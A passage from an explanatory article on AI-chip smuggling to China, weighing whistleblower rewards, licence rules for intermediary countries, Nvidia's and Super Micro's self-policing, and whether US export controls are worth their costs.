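The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme for financial crime, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. At those rates, an informant whose evidence led to a $100 million penalty would receive $10 million to $30 million.

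Rewards for tips cost the government little if they come out of penalties, although officials have to sort useful tips from false ones. They work less well when the guilty company is abroad and has no money the United States can collect. Warehouse workers in Southeast Asia may never have heard of BIS, and American law can do little to protect their jobs. Employees at Super Micro would have been better placed to use the programme.

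The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, but the House had not voted on it, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill will also lapse in January unless the House acts or Congress adds it to another bill.

### Licences for the countries in between

Only one of the five proposals, licence rules for intermediary countries, was already in force, under the November 2026 rule for Thailand and four other countries. BIS can now question the buyer before a server leaves.

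If the rule had applied when Company-1 was placing orders, officials could have compared the size of its orders with those of other buyers in the region, and a false application would have been a separate offence. But false leases could still have deceived officials. Smugglers can also ship through countries the rule does not cover. In the Keelung case, some servers allegedly reached China through Japan.

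The rule causes delays for honest customers, and BIS has to process their applications with its existing staff. An American group is exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so smugglers may try to pose as one. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to make the rule work, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

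Intermediary countries can impose their own controls. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. Both of its seizures in 2026 involved servers falsely declared as components, and they totaled 102 servers, compared with the at least 5,000 that Company-1 bought.

### Whether companies can police themselves

The FDD calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing". Its brief, written a day after the charges became public, gets some details wrong, including the value of the spring shipments, but these errors do not affect its argument. Super Micro lifted both of the holds it had placed on Company-1, and only the government's hold lasted.

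Nvidia responds that its checks work. "Our diligence efforts have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers," a spokesperson told Bloomberg in May, referring to the failed Thai orders in the Zheng case. The example is fair, since Nvidia's check helped stop the sale.

Nvidia's wider record is less convincing. According to the FDD, the company had earlier dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Bloomberg reported that two of Nvidia's official partners in Singapore had come under investigation, and that the Chinese parent of another had disclosed buying Super Micro servers with banned Nvidia chips. Greenwood and Cameron reported that Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its records.

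Even an inspection by Nvidia may not prevent smuggling. Epoch AI describes a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Epoch still lists the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Companies seem better at catching careless strangers like Zheng's group than at catching a large customer with a friend in senior management. Compliance staff depend on senior managers for their jobs, and every refused order costs the company money. These are good reasons to have someone outside the company make the final decision on very large orders.

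### Whether the controls are worth it

Some critics would rather relax the controls than spend more on enforcing them. Reason, a magazine that favours free trade, treats the hidden trackers as a sign that the policy itself is flawed. American companies lose sales, honest buyers face delays, and Chinese customers have more reason to support domestic chipmakers. If smugglers can supply a third of China's computing power anyway, the United States may be accepting these drawbacks for a limited benefit.

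The benefit does not look negligible, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. It projects that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese firms could therefore hardly have replaced all the Nvidia chips they were unable to buy.

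The controls also make computing more expensive for Chinese companies, even when they fail to keep the chips out. Epoch AI says restricted chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At that rate, buyers would have paid $765 million to $1.02 billion for the spring batch, or $255 million to $510 million more than an American company would have. This mark-up also pays for the brokers, warehouses and dummy servers used in the smuggling.

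Others see the case as a success. The FDD itself calls the charges both a major law-enforcement success and an industry failure. Agents identified a co-founder of a large American company, BIS cut off Company-1, and Sun has pleaded guilty. Executives at other server makers now know that investigators may read their messages. Epoch AI thinks disrupting several large operations may have reduced smuggling.

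But the authorities acted late, making the arrests about 17 months after Super Micro first audited Company-1. Prosecutors say the spring batch of GPUs had been in China for most of a year by then. Punishing the people who sent it can discourage others, but it cannot recover the GPUs.

The trade has not stopped. In November 2026, WireScreen found Chinese companies openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. One offered to ship servers from Malaysia to Russia.
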